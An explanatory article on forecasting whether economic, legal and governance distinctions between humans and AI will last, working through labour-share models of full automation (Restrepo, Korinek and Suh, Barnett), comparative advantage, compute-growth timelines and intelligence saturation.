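# Forecasting whether the division between humans and AI will last

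## What is being forecast, and over what horizons

Forecasts about the long-run relation between humans and artificial intelligence (AI) concern what will stay distinctive about people once machines can do most or all of what people do. They all involve a *human-AI boundary*, a lasting difference between humans and machines in what they do, decide or are. The forecasts may address whether human work will still earn a living, whether humans will still govern, or whether "human" and "machine" will still name two different sorts of thing, over periods from a few decades to many centuries. Economists have done much of the formal work, with contributions from lawyers, philosophers and AI researchers.

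Many forecasts start from the premise of *full automation*, meaning that machines can do every task people are now paid to do, at least as well and as cheaply. This is a stronger condition than artificial general intelligence (AGI) as some economists define it. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) defines AGI as the point at which computers could do all valuable work given enough computing power, even if using them that way would cost too much to be worthwhile.

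### Four boundaries

The economic boundary divides paid human work from the work that machines do. Economists usually track it through the *labour share*, the fraction of national income that goes to people for their work. Autor and Thompson's *Beyond Job Displacement* puts it at roughly 60% of value added in today's industrialised economies.

The boundary of authority concerns who makes decisions and who answers for them. These can already be different parties, as when an official signs a ruling that software drafted.

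The legal boundary concerns who counts as a person, able to own property, make contracts and sue. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can grant in parts. One suggested bundle would let an autonomous AI agent hold property and make contracts in exchange for duties such as transparency. On this view, a legislature could move the boundary a little in any session. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) considers a rival approach in which an entity's rights follow from its nature rather than from what is expedient, so the boundary's proper place depends on facts about AI systems that legislation cannot change.

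Another question is whether humans and machines will remain distinct in kind. That distinction would blur if people replaced much of their brains with hardware, or if software ran a working copy of a human mind. The legal boundary would then blur too, because, as *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* points out, many human rights derive from wants and needs fixed by human biology.

One of these boundaries can last while another disappears. Suppose an economy has output of 100, of which 60 goes to wages. Machines then take over all the work that growth depends on, output rises to 6,000, and total wages double to 120. The same number of workers now earn twice as much on average, but the labour share has fallen from 60% to 2%. Restrepo's model has a similar long-run outcome, with average wages at or above their old level and a labour share that tends to zero, provided that computing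 power and human skill are the only scarce resources. Such an economy could also have a constitution that allows only humans to vote, legislate or sit as judges. People would then be well paid and legally in charge, even though their wages were a tiny share of output.

Restrepo lists decision making, policing and national security as likely *bottleneck work*, meaning work without which the economy cannot keep growing. In the model, machines eventually become able to do all of it. Judicial work is instead listed as likely *supplementary work*, which people value but growth does not depend on. Human legislators might therefore hold office while machines made nearly all the decisions. Whether that still counts as human authority depends on whether the legislators could reject the machines' decisions and enforce the rejection.

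Although the boundaries are logically independent, losing one could still lead to the loss of another. Autor and Thompson fear that a democracy might not last long if its citizens mostly look like claimants rather than contributors. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a wider decline in which companies that profit from replacing people use their growing wealth to shape policy and opinion in favour of more replacement, while the mechanisms that kept institutions responsive to humans weaken. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a direct reply to Restrepo, makes the connection in the opposite direction. It argues that an economy full of unchecked AI labour would produce counterfeit value, so humans will keep paid roles directing machines, verifying their output and carrying liability. The argument is weakest on verification, which is itself a paid task that machines would do as well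 and as cheaply as people under full automation. It is stronger on liability, which depends on law rather than skill.

### Why evidence about jobs today does not settle the matter

Most published research on AI and work covers narrower questions: which jobs consist largely of tasks that current AI can do (their "exposure"), how fast firms adopt AI, and who loses income along the way. In *The AI Labor Debate*, Tawil (2026) divides the participants into three groups. The alarmed expect AI to replace much white-collar labour within about a decade, the patient expect gradual change over several decades or longer, and the excited expect AI to create more openings for people than it removes. According to Tawil, they disagree about how fast AI will progress and be adopted, and about how strong job creation will be.

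So far the measured effects are small, and researchers disagree about where they fall. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), found that US unemployment since 2022 had risen by 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records for millions of workers and also found no economy-wide displacement. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. They present this as a description, not as proof that AI caused the gap, and the pattern weakens once they control for education. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*,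 found no jump in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a study from the asset manager Apollo, report slower pay growth in exposed occupations but no job losses. This is nearly the reverse of the payroll study, which found that employment adjusted and base pay did not.

Even if researchers resolved all of this, the long-run question would still be open, mainly because wages need not move in one direction. Two inputs are *complements* if more of one makes the other more valuable, and *substitutes* if one can replace the other. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model an economy whose tasks are complements. While machines can do only some of the tasks, automation raises output and makes human work on the rest scarce and well paid. Past a threshold, so few human-only tasks remain that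 some workers must do tasks that machines can also do. Workers and machines are substitutes in those tasks, so the wage drops to what a machine earns. The economy crosses the threshold when the automated fraction of tasks exceeds capital's fraction of capital and labour combined, which is about 82% at the paper's starting values. Building more machines raises the threshold.

In one simulation, where full automation takes 20 years, wages grow slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. When automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In another simulation, a burst of automation is followed by a long tail of tasks that are hard to automate, and wages collapse early but begin to grow again around year nine. An economist with data from only the opening years could mistake the first economy for a success and the last for a catastrophe.

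The usual reply is that new work that nobody can yet picture may keep arriving, since Autor and Thompson note that about 60% of US employment in 2018 was in specialities that did not exist in 1940. But in that period machines followed scripts that people wrote and could not learn a new occupation. Korinek and Suh add that new occupations recombine old elementary tasks, such as planning, reading and evaluating. A machine that could do all the elementary tasks could do a new occupation as soon as it appeared.

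Another reply appeals to *comparative advantage*. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if they give up less of other goods to make it than a rival does, even if the rival makes everything faster. Suppose a machine can write 100 reports or cook 100 meals in an hour, and a person can write one report or cook four meals. The machine gives up one report for each meal it cooks, while the person gives up only a quarter of a report, so the person should cook. People would therefore still have useful work, but it might not pay well, because nobody will pay more for the person's four meals than the price of the 2.4 minutes of machine time that could produce them.

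### What AI can do in late 2026

Full automation is worth taking seriously as a premise because AI systems have come so far. GDPval is an OpenAI test of professional tasks from 44 occupations, which took people seven hours on average. Tawil reports that expert judges rated the work of GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, as equal to or better than human work 83% of the time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, grades tasks by how long they take a human expert. In January 2026 the best measured model succeeded about half the time on software tasks of around five hours, and the researcher Ajeya Cotra guessed that this figure would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she already thought her guess was much too low (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November leading models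 could finish tasks of about a working week, and that this length was doubling every 3.6 months. METR's own update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that such capabilities are getting harder to measure. Models remain weaker on tasks whose answers are hard to check. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on the everyday tasks of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up on checkable tasks but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

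### Decades, a century, many centuries

Autor and Thompson are highly confident that most adults in 2030 will work for a living in jobs not fundamentally different from today's. They are less certain about 2040 and 2050. Even these two specialists are highly confident only over a short horizon, so it helps to state what a forecaster can assume will stay the same over each period.

A forecast for the next few decades can treat quite a lot as fixed. Many of the people concerned are already alive, their bodies and needs will be much the same, and most present states and legal systems will probably survive in recognisable form. Statistical agencies will still publish a labour share. The capability and cost of AI will vary, as will how fast firms and governments adopt it. All three of Tawil's camps are arguing mostly about this period, and the faster simulations of Korinek and Suh mostly cover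 it too.

Fewer things can be assumed to stay the same over about a century. Scarcity and prices will probably still exist, and people will probably still want some of the same things from one another. Present occupations are a poor assumption, since many of those that existed in 2018 had appeared since 1940. The ownership of machines, the size of the population and the form of government could all be different, and even human biology could change if people learn to alter it.

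Forecasts over many centuries can rest on little beyond physical limits and some general reasoning about competition and accumulation. Korinek and Suh suggest that matter or energy may be the ultimate source of scarcity. Restrepo cites an estimate that the world's computing capacity could grow from about $10^{21}$ operations per second to $10^{54}$. Capacity grew a thousandfold in the 27 years from 1980 to 2007, and at that pace the increase would take roughly 300 years. Long-run results from such models describe where an economy tends but not when it gets there, so readers can easily mistake a statement about the far limit for one about 2060.

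Small annual risks also add up over long horizons. The *hazard rate* is the chance that an arrangement ends in a given year, if it has lasted until then. With a constant hazard $h$, the chance of lasting $T$ years is $(1-h)^T$. At 1% a year, an arrangement has a 74% chance of lasting 30 years, a 37% chance of lasting a century, and about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a millennium. At 0.1% a year, the chances are 97%, 90% and 37%. For human authority to be more likely than not to last a thousand years, the average hazard must be below about 0.07% a year. One way it could be that low is through *lock-in*, a state of affairs that is very unlikely to end once reached.

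Forecasters often begin with a *base rate*, which is how often something has happened in comparable past cases. The cases they choose are the *reference class*, and here the forecast depends heavily on that choice. Crafts that faced a better machine and ruling groups that faced a rival are both plausible reference classes for the future of humans alongside AI, and there is no reason to expect them to have the same base rate.

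### From a vague question to a checkable one

A usable question needs a boundary, a measure, a threshold, a place, a date and an agreed source to judge it by. "Will humans still matter?" lacks these, so people who disagree need not accept the same answer. In *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, Berger (2026) is reasonably confident that AI will not cause "persistent mass unemployment", defined as unemployment on the scale of 2009–13 or worse, for longer. Forecasters could make this claim checkable by asking whether, before 2050, the official US unemployment rate will stay at or above its 2009–13 average for more than five years in a row. The answer would still cover only unemployment, and everyone might have a job even in the example economy above, where the labour share is 2%.

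Similar questions are possible for each boundary. The thresholds below are arbitrary, and every question has a blind spot.

| Boundary | A checkable question | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | Will the US labour share be below 20% in 2075? | Wages that stay high while the share falls |
| Authority | By 2075, will any G20 country let an AI system pass a criminal sentence that no human may overturn? | Human judges who approve whatever a machine proposes |
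| Legal | By 2075, will any UN member state let an AI system own property with no human or company behind it? | Lesser rights and duties that arrive piecemeal |
| Kind | By 2126, will a national court have ruled on whether a claimant is a human or a machine? | Gradual merging that nobody takes to court |

A *conditional forecast*, a forecast of what will happen if a stated event happens first, helps show where forecasters disagree. For example, a forecaster might give an 80% chance of a labour share below 20% in 2075 if full automation arrives by 2050, and a 5% chance if it does not. If the forecaster gives full automation by 2050 a 50% chance, the overall probability is $0.5 \times 0.80 + 0.5 \times 0.05$, or 42.5%. A colleague who accepts both conditional figures but gives full automation only a 10% chance arrives at 12.5%, so their disagreement is about AI rather than economics. The main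 results of Restrepo and of Korinek and Suh are also conditional, so evidence about the pace of AI can affect whether their premises hold but not whether their derivations are correct.

Evidence on all these questions comes in several forms. Economists use models to work out how full automation would affect wages, and whether the price of intelligence would fall once it was plentiful. Experiments measure demand for *human-intrinsic goods*, which people value partly because a human provides them, such as live concerts. The results help indicate whether customers would keep paying for people. Theorists argue over whether competition would gradually end any division between humans and machines, and historians can document earlier divisions and how long they lasted. Researchers can use long economic series to check claims that change has begun, and market prices to check claims that investors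 expect it. Surveys and forecasting panels gather expert judgement, whose usefulness depends on its *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. Scenarios need not include probabilities, and people use them mostly to find decisions that would work in several different futures.

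## Economic models of paid human work after full automation

Employers might still hire people after full automation. No economy has reached that point, so estimates of what they would pay rely on theory. Restrepo models wages in an economy where computing power keeps growing. Korinek and Suh allow for tasks that machines never learn to do. In an essay for Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett considers land and energy, which investment cannot expand.

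### Restrepo's premises

In Restrepo's model, output depends on many kinds of work, and people or machines can supply each kind. The amount of any one kind is

$$X = L + \frac{Q}{\alpha},$$

where $L$ is the human labour devoted to it, $Q$ is the compute devoted to it, and $\alpha$ is the compute that matches one unit of human labour. If machines cannot do the work at all, $\alpha$ is infinite. Doubling the amount of every kind of work doubles output.

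One premise is that AGI arrives, so that $\alpha$ falls to a finite number for every kind of work and stays there. This includes physical work, because Restrepo counts the energy that robots use as part of compute, and work that involves social interaction. Restrepo accepts that a human therapist may offer something a machine lacks, but argues that enough compute could make up for it, for example by running a tireless system that matches the world's best therapists and knows the patient perfectly. People who value dealing with a human for its own sake might disagree. The other premise is that compute is finite at any moment but grows without limit.

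### Why machines take over all bottleneck work

Restrepo gives bottleneck work a more exact meaning than "essential". Work is a bottleneck if, whenever output grows without limit, either the amount of that work or the value of one more unit must also grow without limit. Producing energy is a likely example. With supplementary work, such as design or hospitality, output can grow without limit while both the amount of work and the value of one more unit stay bounded.

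Once every $\alpha$ is finite, machines can be proved to take over all bottleneck work eventually. Spreading the growing compute across all kinds of work is then enough to make output grow without limit. If only people kept doing one kind of bottleneck work, the amount of that work could not keep growing, because the number of people is fixed. By the definition of bottleneck work, the value of one more unit would then keep growing. A machine can produce that unit with $\alpha$ units of compute, and compute does not become more valuable as it becomes more plentiful. The unit therefore eventually becomes worth more than the compute needed to produce it, and firms switch to machines. The proof does not extend to supplementary work, whose value may forever stay below that of the compute a machine would need to do it.

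A made-up economy shows what happens to wages. A meal takes one hour of growing and one hour of delivering, and a machine needs 10 units of compute to do an hour's worth of either task. The economy has 100 people, who each work one hour a day. From the second row of the table onwards, it also has 99,000 units of compute a day.

| What machines can do | Meals a day | Wage, in meals | Labour share |
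|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 0.5 | 100% |
| Grow food | 100 | 1 | 100% |
| Grow and deliver food | 5,000 | 0.5 | 1% |
| The same, with twice the compute | 9,950 | 0.5 | 0.5% |

In the second row, human delivery limits output. Growing 100 meals takes only 1,000 units of compute and the rest sits idle, so an extra unit of compute is worth nothing and the workers earn all the output. In the third row, machines can deliver too. An hour of human work is now worth the 10 units of compute it saves, and since a meal takes 20 units, the wage is half a meal. Adding compute raises output but no longer raises the wage.

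The general result has the same form. If all work is bottleneck work, long-run output is

$$Y = A\left(Q + \sum_s c_s H_s\right),$$

where $H_s$ is the number of people with skill $s$, $c_s$ is the compute it takes to replace one of them in the most compute-intensive work they can do, and $A$ is the output from one more unit of compute. Before full automation, compute and people each need the other. Afterwards they simply add up, and a worker earns $A c_s$, the value of the compute that the worker frees for other uses.

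If some supplementary work stays with people, those who do it earn less than $A c_s$, because at that wage a machine would be worth using instead. Wages stay above zero because compute always has another use, but they no longer depend on the size of the economy. In the third row of the table, output would fall by only 0.5% if half the workforce stopped working, which is what Restrepo's title, *We Won't be Missed*, refers to.

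The labour share can therefore be no higher than the human fraction of all compute:

$$\text{labour share} \le \frac{\sum_s c_s H_s}{Q + \sum_s c_s H_s}.$$

As $Q$ grows without limit, this tends to zero.

### Better off than when?

Restrepo uses a thought experiment to argue that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. If a small representative group of workers moved to a zone without AGI and worked as people did before, each would produce output worth the old average wage, and the main economy would lose output equal to their current wages. Competitive markets already maximise total output, so the move cannot raise it. Current wages must therefore be at least as high as the old ones.

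The economy "before AGI" in this proof has no compute, as in the first row of the meals table. Today's economy is closer to the second row, where machines already make human work scarcer and better paid. In the example, wages halve once machines can deliver, yet the theorem still holds, so it doesn't rule out a fall in wages from today's level.

Restrepo's account of the transition allows for such falls in wages. If compute is scarce, firms automate each kind of work only when they have enough compute to spare, and total wages rise throughout, although particular skills lose value for a time. If software is the constraint, firms already have the compute to run a new program when it works. Workers then suddenly lose the extra pay they earned because their skills were scarce, when machines learn the last task that only those workers could do.

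Better technology could raise wages again. In an extension of the model, machines also do scientific research, and technology improves at $1/\beta$ times the growth rate of compute, where $\beta$ measures how fast new ideas get harder to find. The wage formula then includes the level of technology, so wages rise as technology improves. With $\beta = 3$, they would grow a third as fast as compute. Output would grow faster than wages, so the labour share would continue towards zero.

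### From a limit to dates

The bound on the labour share includes no dates, but figures for human and machine compute can be used to estimate some. Restrepo uses estimates of the brain's computing power as a stand-in for $c_s$. If 8 billion people each perform $10^{16}$ operations per second, human compute is $8 \times 10^{25}$. Restrepo puts machine compute at $10^{21}$. For humans to account for 1% of total compute, machines need 99 times as much compute as humans, or about $8 \times 10^{27}$. That is nearly 8 million times Restrepo's figure, or about 23 doublings, which would take 23 years at one doubling a year or 69 years at one every three years.

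Restrepo's machine figure is based on an estimate for early 2023. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's AI chips at the equivalent of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s. Nvidia rates the H100 at about $2 \times 10^{15}$ 8-bit operations per second, so the total is $3 \times 10^{22}$. This is 30 times Restrepo's figure, with 18 doublings remaining. The table also varies the human figure across the range of brain estimates Restrepo cites.

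| Operations per second, per person | Doublings from $10^{21}$ | Doublings from $3 \times 10^{22}$ | Years from 2026, doubling every 9 months | Every year | Every 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{15}$ | 19.6 | 14.7 | 11 | 15 | 44 |
| $10^{16}$ | 22.9 | 18.0 | 14 | 18 | 54 |
| $10^{17}$ | 26.2 | 21.3 | 16 | 21 | 64 |
| $10^{18}$ | 29.6 | 24.7 | 18 | 25 | 74 |

The starting figures matter little, because a tenfold error in either one moves the answer by only 3.3 doublings. For most of its chip estimates, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives a range that spans a factor of about two, or one doubling. It also notes that it counts each chip's peak rating, which can differ from real performance.

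The growth rate of AI computing capacity matters much more. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, reports that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Newer figures for compute growth are lower. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that compute grew 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. Compute growth may therefore understate how fast useful machine work is growing.

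It would be rash to assume that machine compute will keep doubling every nine months for 14 years. Epoch AI estimates that the chips it counts would draw over 10 gigawatts. After 18 doublings at the same efficiency, they would draw about 2,600 terawatts, while humanity's total energy use today is around 20 terawatts. Even if chips used all 20, they would have to become more than 100 times as efficient. If growth stopped after ten doublings, machine compute would be a thousand times today's level and the human fraction would still be 72%, assuming $10^{16}$ operations per person. The dates therefore depend heavily on energy supply and chip design, which are outside the scope of Restrepo's model.

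The bound also applies only once machines do all bottleneck work. Until then, the people who still do some of it can earn a large premium however much compute exists, as the delivery workers did. Restrepo's result guarantees a labour share below 1% only when machines have taken over the last bottleneck and compute has grown enough. The table gives dates for the growth of compute but not for the automation of the last bottleneck.

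Estimates of the brain's computing power are a rough proxy for the compute a job requires. Korinek and Suh point out that a computer can do a sum in one operation, while a brain probably uses the equivalent of billions. If software can do most jobs with far less compute than a brain uses, the labour share falls sooner.

Uncertainty about how much computation it takes to match the brain affects the wage cap much more than the dates. Suppose that renting an H100 costs $2 an hour. A worker whom $10^{15}$ operations per second could replace would compete with half a chip and could earn at most $1 an hour. The cap is $10 at $10^{16}$ operations per second and $1,000 at $10^{18}$. This range moves the date by ten doublings, and it moves the cap from a wage that would leave the worker destitute to one that would provide a very good living.

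### Whether machines run out of tasks to learn

Restrepo assumes that machines will eventually be able to do all work. Korinek and Suh also consider the possibility that some work will always be beyond them. They rank elementary tasks by complexity, measured as the computation a machine needs to do them, and assume that the maximum complexity machines can handle grows exponentially. If human tasks have a maximum complexity, machines reach it in finite time and wages fall to what a machine earns, however much people save and invest. The argument for a maximum is that a human brain has finite computing power.

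If complexity has no maximum, some tasks always remain for people, and wages depend on whether investment in machines keeps up with automation. With the paper's parameter values, if the fraction of tasks that only people can do shrinks by less than 9% a year, wages grow at twice the rate of shrinkage. In the "business-as-usual" scenario, the fraction shrinks by 1% a year, and both wages and output grow by roughly 2%. Between 9% and 18%, wages still grow, but faster automation slows their growth. Above 18%, investment can't keep up with automation, and wages fall permanently to the machine level, even though some tasks still require people.

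The March 2024 version of the paper gives the labour share in the middle range as tending to one, but its growth rates imply that it tends to zero, since output grows by 18% a year and wages grow more slowly. On that reading, labour's share of income could vanish without full automation, even if wages rose for ever and people were always needed for some work.

The size of the wage collapse depends on where wages start. At the paper's starting values, a worker earns about 1.4 units of output, and wages then fall by nearly two thirds to the machine level of 0.5. A worker in the same model would also earn 0.5 if there were no machines. Korinek and Suh's collapse and Restrepo's guarantee are compatible because the change is measured from a different starting point in each.

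In Korinek and Suh's model, as in Restrepo's extension, automated research would lift wages after a collapse. They find that enough automation makes output and wages rise towards infinity in finite time, whereas growth in Restrepo's extension stays tied to the growth of compute. Korinek and Suh add that scarce resources would probably slow this growth eventually.

Governments could also reserve some tasks for people by law. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for jobs, such as judge and priest, that society might keep for humans after machines can do them. They simulate a planner who wants the fastest possible wage growth in an economy that would otherwise reach full automation in 20 years. The planner begins to hold automation back in year 14, and wages grow exponentially instead of collapsing. The economy loses little output at first but eventually gives up almost all it could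 have produced, so a government would be more tempted every year to abandon the policy.

### Land, energy and the cost of staying alive

The only scarce inputs in Restrepo's main model are compute and human skill. Korinek and Suh show the effect of adding another, a fixed stock of minerals that accounts for 10% of output. Even in the business-as-usual scenario, where human tasks never run out, wages then peak after about 10 years and fall to the machine level after 25. The fixed stock holds back investment, so automation always outpaces it.

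Barnett argues that wages could fall below subsistence, the least a person needs to stay alive. The essay starts from a standard formula for output,

$$Y = A L^a K^b N^c, \qquad a + b + c = 1,$$

where $L$ is labour, $K$ is capital such as factories and roads, $N$ is land, and $A$ is the level of technology. If AGI can replace any worker, each new AGI system adds to $L$. Doubling labour, capital and land together would double output and leave wages unchanged, as if there were a second Earth. But nobody can double the land. Multiplying labour and capital by $m$ with land fixed multiplies the wage by $m^{-c}$.

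With reasonable numbers, the effect on the general wage is modest. If land accounts for 10% of output and machine labour grows to 99 times human labour, the point at which Restrepo's bound reaches 1%, total labour is 100 times what people alone supply. If capital grows in proportion to total labour and technology does not improve, wages fall by 37%, which is painful but far from starvation.

Food, however, takes land, and in the same calculation the wage measured in land falls by 99%. Barnett illustrates this with an economy in which AGI systems can use land so profitably that growing food on it becomes expensive. Whether people can live on their wages therefore depends largely on how much land and energy it takes to feed and house them, and on whether they find ways to need less. Before the Industrial Revolution, wages had a floor because hunger reduced the number of workers until pay recovered.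 Barnett argues that with AGI the floor is the cost of the energy that keeps a machine running, which may be well below the cost of keeping a person alive.

Technological progress pushes wages up. If labour and capital double every year and land accounts for 10% of output, technology has to improve by about 7% a year to keep wages level. Barnett thinks progress may well be fast enough for many years, including some after AGI is in wide use, but it cannot continue for ever. Growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about $10^{129}$, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This is a good argument that progress must end, but weak evidence about the next century, because it does not show how near the limit is.

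Barnett guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance that they will within 100. These are personal judgements that draw on the formula but are not calculated from it. They imply a hazard rate of about 2% a year for the first 20 years and 0.9% a year over the next 80. The falling rate fits awkwardly with an argument for optimism about the near term and pessimism about the long run, though a forecaster who expects wages to crash either early or not at all might defend it. The forecast covers only wages, and Barnett stresses that people could live well on dividends, state benefits or charity.

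Other economists read the same theory more hopefully. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast episode about Restrepo's paper, Benzell and Fradkin discuss whether the average real wage worldwide will be higher a century after AGI than it is today. Benzell gives this a 70% chance, while sharing the worry that AI would use up the resources people need for their own work. Fradkin suggests about 80%, although the episode's written summary lists Fradkin as agnostic. They count from the arrival of AGI and Barnett counts from now, but that cannot explain such a large gap between their forecasts. They mostly disagree with Barnett about how long technology can outpace scarcity, which cannot be determined from any of the models.

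### What comparative advantage does and does not protect

Many people reply to these arguments by citing comparative advantage. The principle is sound, but only some of the claims people base on it follow from it.

People would still have something useful to do, but machines might also do every essential kind of work. Restrepo's slides for *We Won't Be Missed* adapt an example from the economist David Ricardo so that AI bakes bread and people make wine. As compute grows, the supply of bread increases while the supply of wine stays the same. If people need both, another loaf eventually becomes worth less than another bottle, and AI starts making wine as well. Ricardo's theory allows for this, since a large enough country can produce both goods while its small partner specialises in one. The human winemakers stay in business, but AI's cost of making wine now sets the price of theirs.

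A decent wage does not follow either, as the earlier example of reports and meals showed. Barnett also points out that a gain from trade can be too small to buy enough food. A worker's potential earnings depend on the value of compute in its other uses. If machines have more valuable work to do than the available compute allows, an employer will pay well for a person who frees up some of that compute. In that world, intelligence would still be scarce and useful at the margin.

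A stronger version of the reply is that people could always stop trading with machines and work for one another, as in Restrepo's zone without AGI. This would put a floor under wages if the zone had enough land, energy and materials, but the AGI economy might outbid it for all of them. Restrepo concedes that the proof fails in this case, but argues that AGI would probably expand the supply of land and energy. Restrepo adds that even if it did not, total income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise.

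That total matters most to people who receive both kinds of income. Someone who owns a farm could live off it or rent it to a data centre, but comparative advantage gives no such protection to someone who has only their labour to sell. So once land is scarce, whether the reply from comparative advantage works depends on who owns the land.

### What a theorem about a limit can forecast

Restrepo's main result describes what happens as compute grows without end. If its premises hold, the labour share cannot stay near 60% forever, so a forecaster who expects it to must reject a premise. They might think that no amount of compute can replace some workers, that compute will stop growing early, or that extra compute will stop being useful. People can debate each of these claims and gather evidence on it.

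The limit would be the same whether machines took five years or five hundred to learn the last bottleneck task. The labour share could rise for a century first, so a decade of stable or rising labour share would be weak evidence against the theorem.

Benzell gives more than a 90% chance that the labour share will fall to between 5% and 20% within a century of AGI, but less than a 10% chance that it will fall below 1%. One reason is that some payments may need a human recipient. Benzell's example is the *pidyon haben*, a Jewish ceremony in which parents of a firstborn son pay five silver coins to a *kohen*, a man of priestly descent. Fradkin replied that a virtual *kohen* was easy to imagine.

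At $10^{16}$ operations per person, 18 doublings of compute bring the bound on the labour share down to 1%. If machines do all bottleneck work and the labour share is still above 1% after a century, either compute doubled less than once every five and a half years on average or a premise was false. Given the numbers above, Benzell would have to believe one of these, and does question the premise that AI could provide every service.

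Forecasters can also use the theorem to set a minimum probability. If Restrepo's model is right, the chance of a labour share below 1% in 2075 is at least the chance that, by then, machines do all bottleneck work and compute has grown enough to bring the upper bound on that share below 1%. Forecasters have to estimate the chance of those two events from evidence about AI, chips and energy. The chance of a labour share below 1% could be higher than this minimum, because the actual share may fall below 1% before the bound does.

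## Whether intelligence itself keeps its economic value

Restrepo's wage floor depends on compute keeping its value however plentiful it becomes, which other economists doubt. If an extra unit of compute were worth almost nothing, any human work that compute could replace would also be worth almost nothing, and data centre owners would have little of value to sell. So it matters how much intelligence, human or machine, is worth when it is plentiful.

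The "worth" of intelligence can mean three things. Its total usefulness is the output an economy would lose without intelligence. Its price is what a buyer would pay for one more unit, given how much already exists. Its income share is price times quantity, divided by total income. People die without water, yet a litre from the tap costs almost nothing and water companies earn a small part of national income.

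### Why returns to intelligence might saturate

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide the economy into two sectors. The intelligence sector covers everything people could do remotely. The physical sector covers work that needs a body, a machine or someone's presence, so it includes surgery and classroom teaching, however much thought they take. Total output is

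$$Y = \left[\tau P^{\rho} + (1-\tau) I^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho},$$

where $P$ is the output of the physical sector, $I$ is the output of the intelligence sector, $\tau$ is the weight of the physical sector, and $\rho$ measures how easily one can replace the other. Economists usually convert $\rho$ into the *elasticity of substitution*, $\sigma = 1/(1-\rho)$. The two sectors are complements if $\sigma$ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1.

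The simplest case with complements has $\rho = -1$ and $\tau = \tfrac12$, which makes $\sigma$ equal to 0.5 and gives

$$Y = \frac{2IP}{I+P}.$$

One more unit of intelligence then adds $2P^2/(I+P)^2$ to output. If each unit is priced at that amount, intelligence earns a share $P/(I+P)$ of all income. The table holds physical capacity at $P = 1$.

| Intelligence | Output | Price of one more unit | Total income of intelligence | Income share |
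|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 9 | 1.8 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 10% |
| 99 | 1.98 | 0.0002 | 0.02 | 1% |

Output never exceeds 2, however much intelligence there is. The total usefulness of intelligence keeps rising, because without it output would be zero in every row. But its price falls by a factor of 2,500, and even the total income from supplying it shrinks. The rest of the income goes to whoever supplies physical capacity.

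Kording and Marinescu call this *intelligence saturation*. In *The key detail everyone’s getting wrong about AI and the economy*, an essay for general readers, they illustrate it with a baseball batter who, even with an infinitely better brain, would still miss balls that are out of reach.

The ceiling on output is $\tau^{1/\rho}$ times $P$, so it depends heavily on the parameters. With the paper's baseline values, $\tau = 0.2$ and $\sigma = 0.6$, the ceiling is about 11 times $P$ instead of twice $P$. Kording and Marinescu chose that $\tau$ for illustration. They took $\sigma$ from estimates for capital and labour in US manufacturing, because nobody has measured $\sigma$ directly for intelligence and physical work. If $\sigma$ were above 1, output would have no ceiling and the income share of intelligence would rise towards 100%.

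Their case for complements therefore rests on indirect evidence. Information technology never added more than about one percentage point a year to growth, even in the 1990s and 2000s. Research productivity has fallen by 8–10% a year, even as researchers gained more computing power. Saturation could explain both facts, but so could other causes. Information technology may have added little to growth because earlier computers could not do most intellectual work, and research may be getting harder for reasons unrelated to a shortage of laboratories.

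### When physical capacity grows too

Holding $P$ at 1 is a strong assumption, since people could use intelligence to design and run machines that expand physical capacity. Suppose intelligence stays at 99 while $P$ grows.

| Physical capacity | Output | Income share of intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.98 | 1% |
| 11 | 19.8 | 10% |
| 99 | 99 | 50% |

The ceiling on output disappears, and the price and income share of intelligence recover. That price and share depend only on the ratio of $I$ to $P$, so intelligence keeps its share only if physical capacity grows as fast as intelligence does. If both start at 1, and intelligence doubles every year while physical capacity doubles every ten, then after a decade output has quadrupled but intelligence's share of income is only 0.2%. After that, output doubles about once a decade, like physical capacity.

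The recent gap between the two growth rates is large. Kording and Marinescu report that US capital input grew by 3.4% a year between 1987 and 2024, doubling about every 21 years. The price of having AI do a given task halves roughly every six months. Industrial robots fell in price from more than $100,000 to about $20,000 in 30 years, and the decline is slowing. One reader of their essay objected that AI could design robots, and factories for robots, that would quickly multiply its influence on the physical world. The historical figures cannot rule this out, because people designed and built nearly everything those figures cover. They do show how much physical growth would have to speed up.

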